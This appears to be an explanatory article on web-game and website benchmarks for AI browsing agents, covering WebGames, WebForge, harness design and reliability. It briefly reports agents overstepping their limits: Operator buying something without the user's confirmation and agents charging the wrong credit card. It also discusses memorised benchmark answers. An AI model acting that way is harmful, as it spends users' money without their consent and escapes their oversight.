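# Web-game benchmarks for browsing agents and what they show about reliability

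## Browsing agents and the tests built for them

A browsing agent is an AI model that operates a web browser to carry out a request written in ordinary language. It reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the task finished. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use are commercial examples. A dependable agent could take over some of the everyday work people do on websites, such as filling in forms, making reservations and ordering goods.

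Web-game benchmarks test browsing agents on small, self-contained browser tasks. Some are real games. Others require a single skill, such as dragging a slider to an exact position, and are easy for most people. Thomas, Chan and colleagues published a set of more than 50 tasks, *WebGames* (2025), for Convergence Labs, which has its own browsing agent. A score on such a set measures how an agent performs on test pages, and does not by itself show how far to trust the agent with real work on real websites.

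### One errand, step by step

A simple example of an errand in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is finding the cost of a two-year protection plan for a PS4 games console on Amazon. The paper's agent found the console, then the plan, and answered "$30.99".

At each step of such a run, the software around the model, known as the harness, takes a screenshot of the page and draws a numbered box around each element the model can use, a method called Set-of-Marks. The model receives the screenshot, the request and a record of its earlier steps. It writes brief reasoning about what to do next, then names one action from a fixed list called the action space: click a numbered element, type into a box, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, or answer. The harness performs the action in the browser, and the cycle repeats.

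For the PS4 task, a sensible first action is to type the console's name into the search box. The next screenshot shows a page of products, and the model clicks one that matches. It scrolls to the protection plans, reads the price of the two-year plan, and chooses "answer", which ends the run. The harness allows at most 15 steps. If an action fails, the model receives the error message and may try again, but the failed attempt counts as a step. The model keeps the full record of its reasoning and actions but receives only the three most recent screenshots, because a long series of old pages may confuse it.

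The model decides when to stop. In the WebGames trials of Thomas and colleagues, a run continued until the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was complete or the run reached its step limit. Nothing in this loop checks whether the model is right. An agent that read the one-year price by mistake would return it just as it would the correct price. The person would then have a silent error, which is a run that went wrong but that the agent reports as done.

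### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, defines the terms for web tasks, and they fit the PS4 errand well. At step t, the browser and the website are in a state sₜ, which includes everything that could affect what happens next, such as scripts, stored data and content further down the page. The agent receives only a partial observation oₜ, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action aₜ based on the request and the history so far. A transition rule then determines the next state, sₜ₊₁, from the current state and the action. At the end of the run, the test assigns a reward r, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure.

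"Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the environment's state. A shopping site may not show that a product is out of stock until checkout, so an agent can act sensibly on what it sees and still fail.

The transition rule affects whether a test can be repeated. In a copy of a website with fixed contents, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, but on a live website it may not. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), a paper on planning for long web tasks, treats browsing as inherently random because pages can change unpredictably as well as in response to the agent. Two runs of the same agent on a live site can therefore differ because the model's output varies and because the site changes, while on fixed pages only the model's output varies.

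Some tests use a finer reward than 0 or 1. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop in which an agent buys a product to match a written instruction. Their reward is

r = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

where "price met" counts as 1 if the product is within budget and 0 otherwise. One instruction requests sneakers that are good in rain, with puffy soles, in black and blue, for under $90. That makes two attributes, one option and a price, so the divisor is 4. An agent that buys rainproof, soft-soled sneakers within budget but in red earns 3/4, assuming a full type match. The best model in the original study averaged 62.4 points out of 100, yet it met the whole instruction in only 28.7% of runs. The second figure is the success rate, the share of attempts that meet the full goal. It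 is the more useful of the two to a customer, who would have to send the red shoes back.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. Reliability is how dependably it succeeds when someone repeats the task, or when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as a reworded request. One successful run is enough to show capability, but it is very little evidence of reliability.

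Consider two agents that each succeed in 80% of attempts at a set of ten errands. The first completes eight of the errands every time and never completes the other two. The second completes any of the ten about four times in five, with no pattern to its failures. Their success rates are identical, but the owner of the first agent can delegate eight errands and do two by hand, while the owner of the second has to check every result. If the second agent repeats one errand on five days, and the runs are independent, the chance of five good results is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. (This quantity, the probability that all k attempts succeed, has the name pass^k.)

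Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, and robustness means that its performance stays stable when conditions shift. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that its failures do limited damage. They treat all four as independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be highly reliable on the tasks it handles.

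A person who delegates work needs an agent that is reliable as well as capable, because an unreliable agent replaces the work of doing the task with the work of checking it. Errors can also do more harm than wasting time. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined a large set of agent runs and found agents using the wrong credit card in flight-booking tasks. A plain success rate counts a wrong charge the same as a badly formatted answer.

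### Four kinds of test

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebForge* that existing benchmarks cannot be realistic, repeatable and easy to extend all at once. The four main kinds of test differ in which of these aims they prioritize.

Small hermetic challenges, such as those in WebGames, favour repeatability and low cost. A hermetic test runs entirely on pages that the testers control. WebGames runs inside the browser, so a tester can easily open the public site or host a copy. Each challenge displays a code when the agent solves it. These tests are less realistic, since a page with one puzzle lacks most of what surrounds a task on a shop's or an airline's site. Thomas and colleagues compare some challenges to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on a single component. The comparison implies that an agent that cannot drag an object will fail wherever a website requires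 dragging, but may still fail to complete a long booking even if it drags perfectly.

Hosted copies of websites come closer to ordinary use. REAL imitates 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, and sets 112 tasks on them. Its designers fixed the prices, dates and messages so that every run starts from the same point. An agent can "pay" for a room without spending money, and testers can introduce slow connections or errors, which they cannot do on a company's real site. But the copies leave out logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Yuan and colleagues object that controlled sites generally make agents look more robust than they are, because they have no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. The objection applies only in part to REAL, where testers can simulate delays. Copies are also expensive to build by hand. WebForge instead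 uses AI agents to write the sites and add pop-ups and delays. Of 1,260 tasks generated this way, 934 passed an automatic check that they were solvable.

Live-website tests use real public sites, which makes them realistic. Online-Mind2Web, introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), has 300 tasks on 136 sites. Its weakness is that the sites keep changing. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from an older benchmark, Mind2Web, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Grading is also laborious, because the right answer may change from week to week. When Xue and colleagues tested six agents, at least two people judged each run and a third settled disagreements.

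Even tests on live websites cover only part of the web. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) began with 139 popular sites and dropped 31 that blocked automated access or required a login. The best of eight agents still completed only 8.0% of the tasks on the remaining 108 sites, but the selection leaves out work behind a login, such as email and banking, where an error could be especially harmful.

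Browser games are the fourth kind of test. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 34 games, including Flappy Bird, Minesweeper and Wordle, and 170 tasks. Browser games take little computing power to run, vary in their demands and are easy to reset. The testers read the score or the player's position directly from the game's internal data, so grading needs no human or AI judge. By default the game pauses while the model thinks, which separates the quality of a decision from its speed. This makes comparison fairer but removes a real difficulty, since websites do not wait for slow agents, so the benchmark also includes an unpaused version. The games are useful because they test perception, timing and planning. Ouyang and colleagues found that agents often made meaningful partial progress but were far from completing tasks reliably.

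Measuring reliability requires repeated runs, which raises the cost of testing. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, some of them outside web browsing, or a little under $2 a run. At that average, one pass over 300 tasks costs around $550 and ten passes cost around $5,500, excluding the cost of human judges.

### From World of Bits to WebGames

The first of these tests predate the large language models that now drive browsing agents. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained agents to complete web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated the answers on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that the tasks would stay the same offline. The project also produced MiniWoB, a collection of small artificial pages that resembles today's hermetic challenges.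 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is a direct descendant of this work. Casey Chu, who helped develop it, said that the codename for its computer-use part was "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

WebShop extended the tasks from single pages to whole shopping trips in 2022, with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. Human experts completed 59% of the tasks, about twice the rate of the best model. Yao and colleagues also tested their agents on Amazon and eBay and found similar performance, an early sign that skill on a simulated site can transfer to real ones.

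In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built four kinds of working website: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system. They avoided live websites because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes would make comparisons over time unfair. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

In January 2024, He et al. instead tested their WebVoyager agent on 15 live sites, where it completed 59.1% of 643 tasks. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on the same benchmark. Xue et al. then tested a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so a large part of those high scores may reflect easy tasks. Benchmarks were also hard to compare because each had its own methods. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*,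 de Chezelles, Gasse et al. (2025) addressed this with a common interface, which they used to run six models on six benchmarks.

WebGames, released in February 2025, went back to using small pages, which avoid the instability of live sites and the work of hosting large copies of them. In the first trial, people solved 95.7% of its challenges, and GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose models, solved 41.2%. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

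The value of a newer, higher score to someone with an errand to delegate depends on how the challenges work, how much of the result comes from the harness rather than the model, and whether the grading is correct. That person also needs to know which skills agents still fail at, when an agent refuses a task or falls for a misleading page, whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again, and whether success on a test page carries over to a real website. The answers determine which work a person can hand over and how much of it still needs checking.

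## How the challenges are designed

The original version of WebGames has 51 challenges. Each has a title, a one-line description and a browser task, such as uploading a file or clicking a moving target.

### Five principles and five categories

Thomas and colleagues designed the challenges around five principles. The challenges should be straightforward for people and expose the limits of current AI systems. The tests are self-contained, and each challenge displays a code, called a completion token, when it is solved, so success can be verified objectively. Each challenge also focuses on one ability, so developers can learn from a failure what to work on.

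Thomas and colleagues name five categories but do not sort the 51 challenges into them. The challenge descriptions still make it easy to find an example of each category.

| Category | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic browser operations | Button Megastar | Click everything on the page |
| Advanced input | Slider Symphony | Move vertical sliders until the boxes line up |
| Cognition and memory | River Crossing | Take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage safely across a river |
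| Workflow | Shop Admin | Change product prices in a shop's admin panel |
| Interactive entertainment | Brick Buster | Break all the bricks |

The categories are not all based on the same criterion. "Advanced input" refers to how the agent uses the mouse and keyboard, while "interactive entertainment" refers to the type of page. Frog Crossing, in which the agent steers a frog across a busy road, is a game but could equally count as a test of keyboard input. A category's score is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the challenges in it.

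### Does a failure point to one missing skill?

A challenge that focuses on one ability works like a unit test. If a program's sales tax function fails its test, the programmer knows where to look, whereas a failed checkout could have many causes. Thomas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Slider Symphony. If an agent cannot line up the boxes, the developer learns that it cannot operate sliders.

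This reasoning can be checked against newer studies, which record where in a task the agent went wrong. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiniWeb, a group of 65 linked artificial websites with 369 tasks. It breaks each task into skills from a list of 37, such as filtering with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell, and gives a separate verdict on each skill. It tests ten agents that use small models whose weights anyone can download. In 72% of failed drags, the agent had found the right slider or drawing area and went wrong during the gesture or just after it, probably because an agent usually plans the whole drag from one screenshot and sees the resulting value only after letting go. The sample is small, with 17 drags per agent, but it supports the unit-test argument that a failed slider challenge usually indicates a problem with dragging.

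Passing a slider challenge is weaker evidence that an agent can drag. When agents in the same study set a slider exactly, they often pressed the arrow keys or typed the value instead. An agent that passes this way can still fail on a page that accepts only the mouse.

An agent can fail even a very small task for several reasons. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 tasks, each built around one of 97 standard page components, such as a date picker or a menu. People needed fewer than three steps on average. Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed runs by cause. In the most common type of failure, 20.2% of the total, the agent had the right control but could not set the right value. In 19.9% it lost an open menu or a selection before saving, in 11.6% it never confirmed its choice, and in 11.2% it picked the wrong element. Part of this spread comes from the variety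 of components, but a single component can also combine several demands. For example, moving the bar between two window panes takes a person one or two steps, but an agent has to spot a very thin line, drag it precisely and check the result.

The harness may also cause failures. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the ComponentBench tasks when it received a text description of the page and could refer to elements by number. With only a screenshot and pixel positions, it passed 48.9%. The model and the tasks were the same in both cases, so a developer who saw only the lower figure might blame the model for a weakness in the harness.

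The WebGames challenges vary in how well they isolate an ability. Scroll Vertical, Right Click Reveal and File Upload come close, because the agent has almost nothing to work out and only one operation to perform. In Color Harmony, the agent has to judge a colour by eye and mix it with red, green and blue sliders, so a wrong colour could come from either step. File Credentials also combines several steps, as the agent has to download a file, read the login details inside and enter them in a form. The tags in the benchmark's public data roughly indicate how common such mixing is. Each challenge has between one and four tags, and only four of the 51 challenges have just one. This count overstates the mixing because some tags overlap (File Upload has both "file" and "upload"), but the workflow challenges in particular are closer to tests of a whole program than to unit tests.

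One way to find the cause of a failure is to keep the request the same and change the page. In *WebPageBench* (2026), a generator turns 25 original tasks into 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. If an agent reliably passes the original and fails the variant, the new control is the probable cause. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) instead starts with records of longer tasks and identifies the skills missing from them. On a question-and-answer site, for example, Claude's computer-use agent navigated well but inspected individual items too rarely. This method can show that an agent did not use a skill, but it is less good at showing that the agent tried and failed, because a half-finished attempt is often impossible to label. An isolated challenge avoids that problem because the tester knows in advance what the agent should be attempting.

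The unit-test argument also assumes that small skills add up to large tasks, which was roughly true on MiniWeb. The ten agents passed 62% of one-skill tasks on average, and their average success on tasks with n skills stayed within 3.8 percentage points of 0.62ⁿ. By that rule, agents complete a three-skill task about 24% of the time. But some skills matter much more than others. Pham-Dinh and colleagues compared how the agents ranked on each skill with how they ranked on whole tasks. The two rankings were almost identical for choosing among fixed options (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement) but had little in common for typing text (0.21). Ten agents are too few for precise figures, but the difference is a reason to be careful with a plain average over challenges, which counts a typing test as much as any other.

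### The 150-challenge version

Later in 2025, Thomas and colleagues presented a larger version at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It has 150 challenges in five new domains: technical fluency, real-time responsiveness, adversarial resistance, cognitive abilities and visual comprehension.

The new domains group challenges by the ability they test, whereas some of the old categories grouped them by type of page. Brick Buster is a game and Bullseye is an exercise in clicking an accelerating target, but both would fit under real-time responsiveness. Challenges in which the page tries to deceive the agent now have their own domain, adversarial resistance, and there is no longer a workflow heading. The new grouping is more useful to someone choosing an agent, because a low score for real-time responsiveness suggests that the agent may struggle on pages with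 time limits, while a low score for entertainment has no obvious meaning for office work.

Even after the regrouping, a single challenge can test more than one ability. An agent can fail Bullseye because it is slow or because it misjudges the target's position, and only slowness is a problem of responsiveness. Category scores cannot be compared across the two versions, since both the groups and the challenges in them have changed. The reported human success rate is the same in both versions, although the number of challenges has almost tripled. If the figure comes from the first trial, it does not show that people find the newer challenges equally easy.

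### Public answers and practice

WebGames is easy to use because it is public and its original challenges are fixed, but this also means its answers can end up in a model's training data. The benchmark's data file lists each challenge with its completion token. A model that memorized this file during training could give the correct token without solving the challenge. It is unknown whether any model has done this, but testers can reduce the risk by changing the tokens on a private copy.

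Changing the tokens does not stop a model from using a memorized solution when the puzzle is famous. The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle is centuries old, and the Towers of Hanoi, another WebGames challenge, is a standard programming exercise. A model has almost certainly met both in its training data. Passing these challenges shows that a model can carry out a known solution in a browser, which is useful, but it is poor evidence that the model can plan.

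Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect, and it can raise a score without making the agent more useful. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 3,100 recordings of single skills. On one-skill tasks from websites not used in training, its success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. On whole tasks from the same websites, it rose only from 38.7% to 39.2%, and on the live-website test Online-Mind2Web it fell from 17.9% to 8.6%. The trained agent had learned from very short examples and often stopped too early.

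The model had learned real skills. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues added a planner that gave it one step at a time, it completed 58.1% of the whole tasks, while the untrained model with the same planner completed 45.2%. But a tester who saw only the one-skill results would have expected an improvement that appeared only with the planner. The same could happen with an agent trained on WebGames or similar pages. Scores on small skills may predict success on long tasks among agents without such training, but stop predicting it once developers train for the small skills alone.

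### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Designing challenges around the current limits of AI helps developers find faults, but it also makes the challenges an unrepresentative sample of what people do on the web. Other benchmarks have the opposite bias. Pham-Dinh and colleagues used an AI model to label the interactions in 15,700 tasks from WebArena, WebShop, WebVoyager and Mind2Web. Dragging made up 0.3% of about 52,000 labels, so it appeared in at most one task in a hundred, and file uploads did not appear. In the original WebGames, about one challenge in ten is tagged for dragging or sliders. Neither proportion necessarily matches ordinary use. An agent that fails half of WebGames may therefore handle far more than half of a typical person's web tasks, or far less if those tasks are long.

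Keeping the tasks that one model fails can also distort comparisons between models. That model will do badly on them by construction, so a newer model with different weaknesses will look better by comparison than it really is.

Guan and colleagues provide a partial test of this worry. After their main experiment, they created ComponentBench-Core, a set of 912 new tasks concentrated on the kinds of interaction where agents had done worst. Gemini 3 Flash, working from screenshots alone, fell from 85.4% on the full set to 60.9% on Core. Claude Opus 4.6, which had not been part of the main experiment, passed 65.4% of the Core tasks, so they were evidently hard for more than the models that had guided their selection. The new tasks were also longer, taking people 5.2 steps on average instead of 2.7, so some of the drop probably reflects ordinary difficulty rather than a weakness specific to agents.

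### Generated tasks with planned difficulty

Thomas and colleagues planned to add difficulty tiers and procedurally generated content, meaning material that a program creates afresh. WebForge has both. Its difficulty comes from a plan instead of from a record of what models got wrong. Yuan and colleagues rate each task from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions:

- the number of page changes
- the number of options to compare on a page
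- the amount of clicking and form-filling
- the reliance on charts and images
- the density of the information
- the reasoning or calculation required
- the risk of an irreversible mistake

A task at the hardest overall level must have at least two dimensions at level 3 and at least two at level 2. One AI agent writes the plan, a second builds the site, and a third repairs it and adds disturbances. A fourth then follows the written solution in a real browser to confirm that it works.

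One task at the hardest level is to book a garden for a wedding in May 2026. The customer wants premium catering for 80 guests, one of the cheaper dates, white roses in full bloom and, if possible, a Saturday. The agent has to read the cheaper dates (15 to 31 May) from a coloured calendar and the roses' peak (13 to 19 May) from a chart. The only Saturday in both periods is 16 May. Rental of $3,200 and catering of $7,200 come to $10,400. A 10% service fee, listed on the venue's overview page, brings the total to $11,440.

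This task mixes many abilities, but Yuan and colleagues can still partly diagnose a failure. A wrong booking produces a genuine-looking confirmation code that depends on the mistake, with different codes for an otherwise suitable date that is not a Saturday, the wrong catering and the wrong number of guests. The tester can see which part of the order was wrong, though not always why. In WebForge's own check of this task, the agent typed the correct date, but the form changed it to "0516-02-02" and set the rental price to $0. The agent noticed, corrected the date and eventually completed the booking. An agent that missed the problem would probably have failed because of the faulty date field, an unplanned difficulty.

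The seven dimensions also overlap. Tasks with more page changes usually need more reasoning (a correlation of 0.754), and the average correlation between any two dimensions is 0.495. If success falls as one rating rises, the cause may be another dimension. There is better evidence for the visual rating, which covers charts and images, because Yuan and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Pro on the same tasks without screenshots. Its success rate fell by about 3 points on tasks with a visual rating of 1 and by about 27 points on tasks with a rating of 3. Only the screenshots changed, so the rating seems to measure how much a task depends on seeing the page.

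In the wedding task, a cookie banner appears one second after the page loads, and an advertisement covers the page after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. The random delay is realistic, but it can make the advertisement appear at different points in two runs of the same agent. *StressWeb* (2026) instead uses reproducible disturbances, so testers can compare runs with and without them and trace the additional failures to a cause.

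AI-written tasks may also favour the models that write them. Guan and colleagues, who also used AI to write their tasks and pages, acknowledge that such a benchmark may contain patterns specific to the models that generated it. For the wedding task, Gemini 3 Pro drafted the plan and Claude Opus 4.5 revised it. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first and second on WebForge overall. Both are also strong on other benchmarks, so they may not have benefited from familiarity with the tasks, but the results cannot rule it out.

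WebForge also lacks the human check that WebGames has. Its solvability test starts from a written solution, so it shows that a task is possible but not that a person would find the task easy or the request clear. Of the 301 tasks at the easiest level, 15 were not solved by any of the 14 model configurations that Yuan and colleagues tried. Some of these tasks may be faulty, or hard in ways that the ratings do not measure.

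Generating tasks protects against memorised answers only if testers keep generating new ones. Once a set of 934 tasks is public, later models can train on it, just as they can on the original WebGames. Testers can avoid this by creating a new set for each round, but they then depend on the difficulty ratings to keep the sets comparable.

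## How the agent sees the page and acts on it

The model sees and acts on the page only through the harness, whether a person designed the challenge or a program generated it. If the harness leaves out something the task depends on, or provides no way to take the right action, the agent fails however well the model reasons.

### Three views of a page

Most harnesses present a page as a plain screenshot, a screenshot with numbered elements, or a text outline called the accessibility tree. These views differ, for example, in how they present a date picker, the small calendar that opens on many booking forms.

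A model working from a plain screenshot has to give the pixel position of the day it wants on the calendar, which may be a square only 24 pixels wide. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably place boxes around targets so small and close together. In the paper's October 2025 tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser sometimes took several minutes to choose a day from such a calendar. A screenshot also omits anything further down the page and anything that happens between one image and the next.

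The Set-of-Marks method numbers the elements on a page so that the model can pick a number instead of specifying where to click. The harness finds the elements in the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. *VisualWebArena* (2024) adapted the method to web pages. The method works well on a page with a handful of buttons, but on a calendar the numbers crowd together and hide the dates. Each number also stands for a whole element, so the model cannot use it to specify a point halfway along a slider.

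The accessibility tree is a text outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers and similar software. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the part of the DOM that matters for displaying the page's contents. It is far shorter than the page's code. In Vardanyan's example, a form field for a weight in kilograms took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree. A well-built calendar appears in the tree as a list of labelled dates, so the model can pick 14 November without having to locate it on the screen. But many sites leave buttons unlabelled, so the button that opens the calendar may have no name in the tree. The tree can also misrepresent which elements are on top, so an agent that relies on it may click a button covered by a dialog.

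The views differ most on a canvas, an area where a page paints pixels directly instead of creating elements. Google Sheets, Figma, Canva and many browser games work mainly this way. A figure painted on a canvas has no entry in the tree and no element for the harness to number. A screenshot shows the figure, but the model needs pixel positions to click on it. An agent that works from the tree alone could therefore be unable to play a simple game, even if it is very good at forms.

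Because every view has gaps, many harnesses combine them. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, the setup with the accessibility tree also included a screenshot, so the 34-point gap for GPT-5 mini is the difference between a screenshot with the tree and a screenshot alone. Their tasks consist mostly of operating one control exactly, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be elsewhere. The vendor nekuda's own test, *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), covered more ordinary tasks across eight sites. It found success rates between 84% and 94% for methods that used screenshots or page structure, and 97% when the site gave the agent ready-made tools.

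### Ways of acting

The ways an agent can act on a page matter as much as how it sees the page. *WorkArena* (2024) describes BrowserGym, the common interface for web tests, which lets a tester choose among several kinds of action. The model can name an element, give pixel coordinates, or write Python code that controls the browser. Coordinates can reach anything visible, but the model must place them accurately, which it can avoid by naming an element if the harness has recognized it. Element names also make it easier for the harness to check a button's label before clicking and stop the agent from pressing "delete" or "refund" without permission.

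The harness also determines what feedback the model gets about its mistakes. De Chezelles and colleagues designed BrowserGym to return error messages, as the WebVoyager harness does. But a click on the wrong button produces no error message, so the model has to detect the mistake from the page.

The number of actions in a "step" also varies. Guan and colleagues gave every agent 20 steps per task. In three of their four setups, a step was one action. The fourth used Browser-Use, an open-source harness that allows up to four actions per step, so its agents could take up to 80 actions. Guan and colleagues treat this setup as a reference point with extra tools rather than as an equal of the other three. Two benchmarks with the same step limit may also allow very different numbers of actions.

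### The original WebGames harness

In the first WebGames trial, Thomas and colleagues used a harness that captured the page at each step as a JPEG image and listed its numbered elements. It sent the model the image, the list and the previous observation, and dropped anything older. The model wrote out its reasoning and then called one tool. This repeated until the model declared the task complete or used up its steps.

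The model has only two observations in view, so all it keeps of a page it saw three steps earlier is what it wrote down at the time. This matters little for clicking a single button but a lot for comparing many products in a shop. The images are still, so the model has to infer movement from two pictures taken seconds apart. JPEG compression also discards some fine detail, which may make it harder to match a colour exactly or copy a pattern pixel by pixel.

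The agent's eight tools limit it most. They let it go to an address, search Google, click, type, scroll, go back, wait and reload. It has no tool for dragging, hovering, right-clicking, pressing a single key or choosing a file from the computer. VisualWebArena, published a year earlier, offered hovering, key combinations and switching between tabs. The table compares some of the WebGames challenges with the eight tools.

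| Challenge | What it requires | Closest tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Slider Symphony | Dragging sliders to exact positions | Click |
| Color Harmony | Setting three colour sliders | Click |
| Right Click Reveal | A right click | Ordinary click |
| File Upload | Choosing a file from the computer | None |
| File Credentials | Downloading a file and opening it | Go to an address |
| Frog Crossing | Pressing direction keys at the right moment | Type |
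| Brick Buster | Steering a paddle continuously | None |

Some of the seven may have workarounds. A downloaded text file might open in the browser, and a menu that appears on hover may also open when the agent clicks it. But if all seven are out of reach, a model that never made a mistake could solve at most 44 of the 51 challenges, or 86%. The ceiling may be lower, since other challenges also involve dragging. A zero on Slider Symphony in this trial reflects the limits of the tools and doesn't show whether the model could line up the boxes if it could move them.

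However, missing tools do not explain most of the failures. GPT-4o solved 21 of the 51 challenges (41.2%), and the seven in the table account for less than a quarter of the 30 it failed.

Only Claude could control the mouse by coordinates, through Anthropic's computer-use feature, so it could in principle point at parts of the page that had no number. It still scored below GPT-4o. The comparison does not establish which model was better at browsing, because Claude had to aim the mouse at elements that GPT-4o could choose by number.

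### An agent that solved 45 of 53

Vardanyan built an agent with a much fuller set of tools and reported a much higher score. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and the paper draws on about a year of running that agent for real users. Vardanyan's main claim is that the design of the harness, rather than the model's ability, determines whether a browsing agent succeeds.

The agent works mainly from the accessibility tree. After every action, the harness supplies a fresh copy, which Vardanyan calls a snapshot. When the tree is not enough, the model can request a screenshot. It can also pass the screenshot to a second model, which finds the clickable areas and lists them as labelled elements. Vardanyan also tried laying a chess-style grid over the page so that the model could name a square, but abandoned it because a grid fine enough to separate small buttons covered up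 the page.

Each element in a snapshot has a reference number, which can go out of date when the page redraws. Element 10 might be "Cancel" before the redraw and "Delete" after it. The harness therefore attaches a version number to every reference and refuses any action that uses an old one. This protects against an especially bad error, in which the harness presses the wrong button even though the model chose the right one.

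The tools include almost everything missing from the original list. The agent can right-click, hold a button down, hover, press keys, drag one element onto another, upload files and switch tabs. It can also send several actions at once. On a form with 28 fields, GPT-5.1 needed 38 tool calls and 245 seconds when it filled in one field at a time, and 10 calls and 105 seconds when it grouped them. Grouping suits independent fields better than forms where an early entry changes the rest, because the model does not see the change until the whole group has run.

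Memory also works differently than in the WebGames harness. The agent keeps only the latest snapshot, and with each action the model writes a short note on whether the last step worked, what to remember and what to do next. Its harness keeps the most recent 40 to 50 steps in detail and shortens or drops earlier ones. In one comparison, an agent that kept its full history held more than 43,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) after 15 actions, while the shortened history levelled off at about 12,600.

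A small, cheap model trims long pages further before the main model reads them, removing what seems irrelevant, such as most of a long product list. In Vardanyan's cost test, this reduced the page text from about 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. The agent made 34% more tool calls, because it sometimes had to request parts that the small model had removed, but the total cost fell by 57%. The small model is instructed to keep the first five items of a repetitive list, so if the task is to find the cheapest of 50 products, it may well remove the right one. The main model sees a marker where text is missing and can request the rest, but it may not do so.

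On WebGames, the agent solved 45 of 53 challenges, or about 85%. The best agent listed in the benchmark's own repository, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Browser-Use, had solved about 50%. Vardanyan sorts the eight failures into three groups:

- Five required visual precision. They include Slider Symphony, Color Harmony and Pixel Copy, in which the agent has to reproduce a pattern exactly.
- Two were real-time games, Brick Buster and Frog Crossing. They call for reactions in under a second, and the agent took three to five seconds per action.
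- One, Block Stack, required control of the cursor's direction and speed, which separate tool calls cannot provide.

Vardanyan attributes the real-time failures to the agent's speed and the Block Stack failure to its tools, and both explanations are convincing. The cause of the visual failures is less clear. The drag tool moves from one element to another, but a slider's stopping place is usually just a point on a track. Even a model that could see exactly where to stop couldn't specify that point directly with this tool. It could try the arrow keys, but not every slider accepts them. At least some of the five visual failures may therefore come from the harness rather than the model's vision.

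### How much of the gain came from the model?

The gap between the two agents is about 35 percentage points, and Vardanyan's results cannot show how much of it comes from the harness and how much from the model. Vardanyan names GPT-5.1 as the model in the cost tests, one of which was a WebGames shopping challenge, but does not name the model behind the 53-challenge result. If it was also GPT-5.1, it was more than half a year newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In discussing the result, Vardanyan credits the model's reasoning as well as the tools and the design, which is a more cautious account than the paper's main claim.

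Missing tools are a weaker explanation here than they would be in a comparison with the original trial. The rival agent ran on Browser-Use instead of the eight-tool list, and Guan and colleagues describe Browser-Use as rich in tools and page information.

The harness could still account for most of the gain. Guan and colleagues found a difference of almost the same size when they changed only the interface of one model, but they used different tasks, so their result shows only that an effect of 35 points is possible. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro in Vardanyan's harness, and Vardanyan's model in Browser-Use, would have given a much clearer picture of how much the harness contributed. Without those runs, the safest conclusion is that a well-equipped agent could solve most of WebGames by November 2025.

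### The same model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 provides the comparison that Vardanyan's study lacks. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, where players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score measures how efficiently the model uses actions compared with people, so it is not a simple success rate. Models receive each frame as text, so differences in score between setups have little to do with vision or pointing and mostly reflect what the model can remember.

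In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes old material. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

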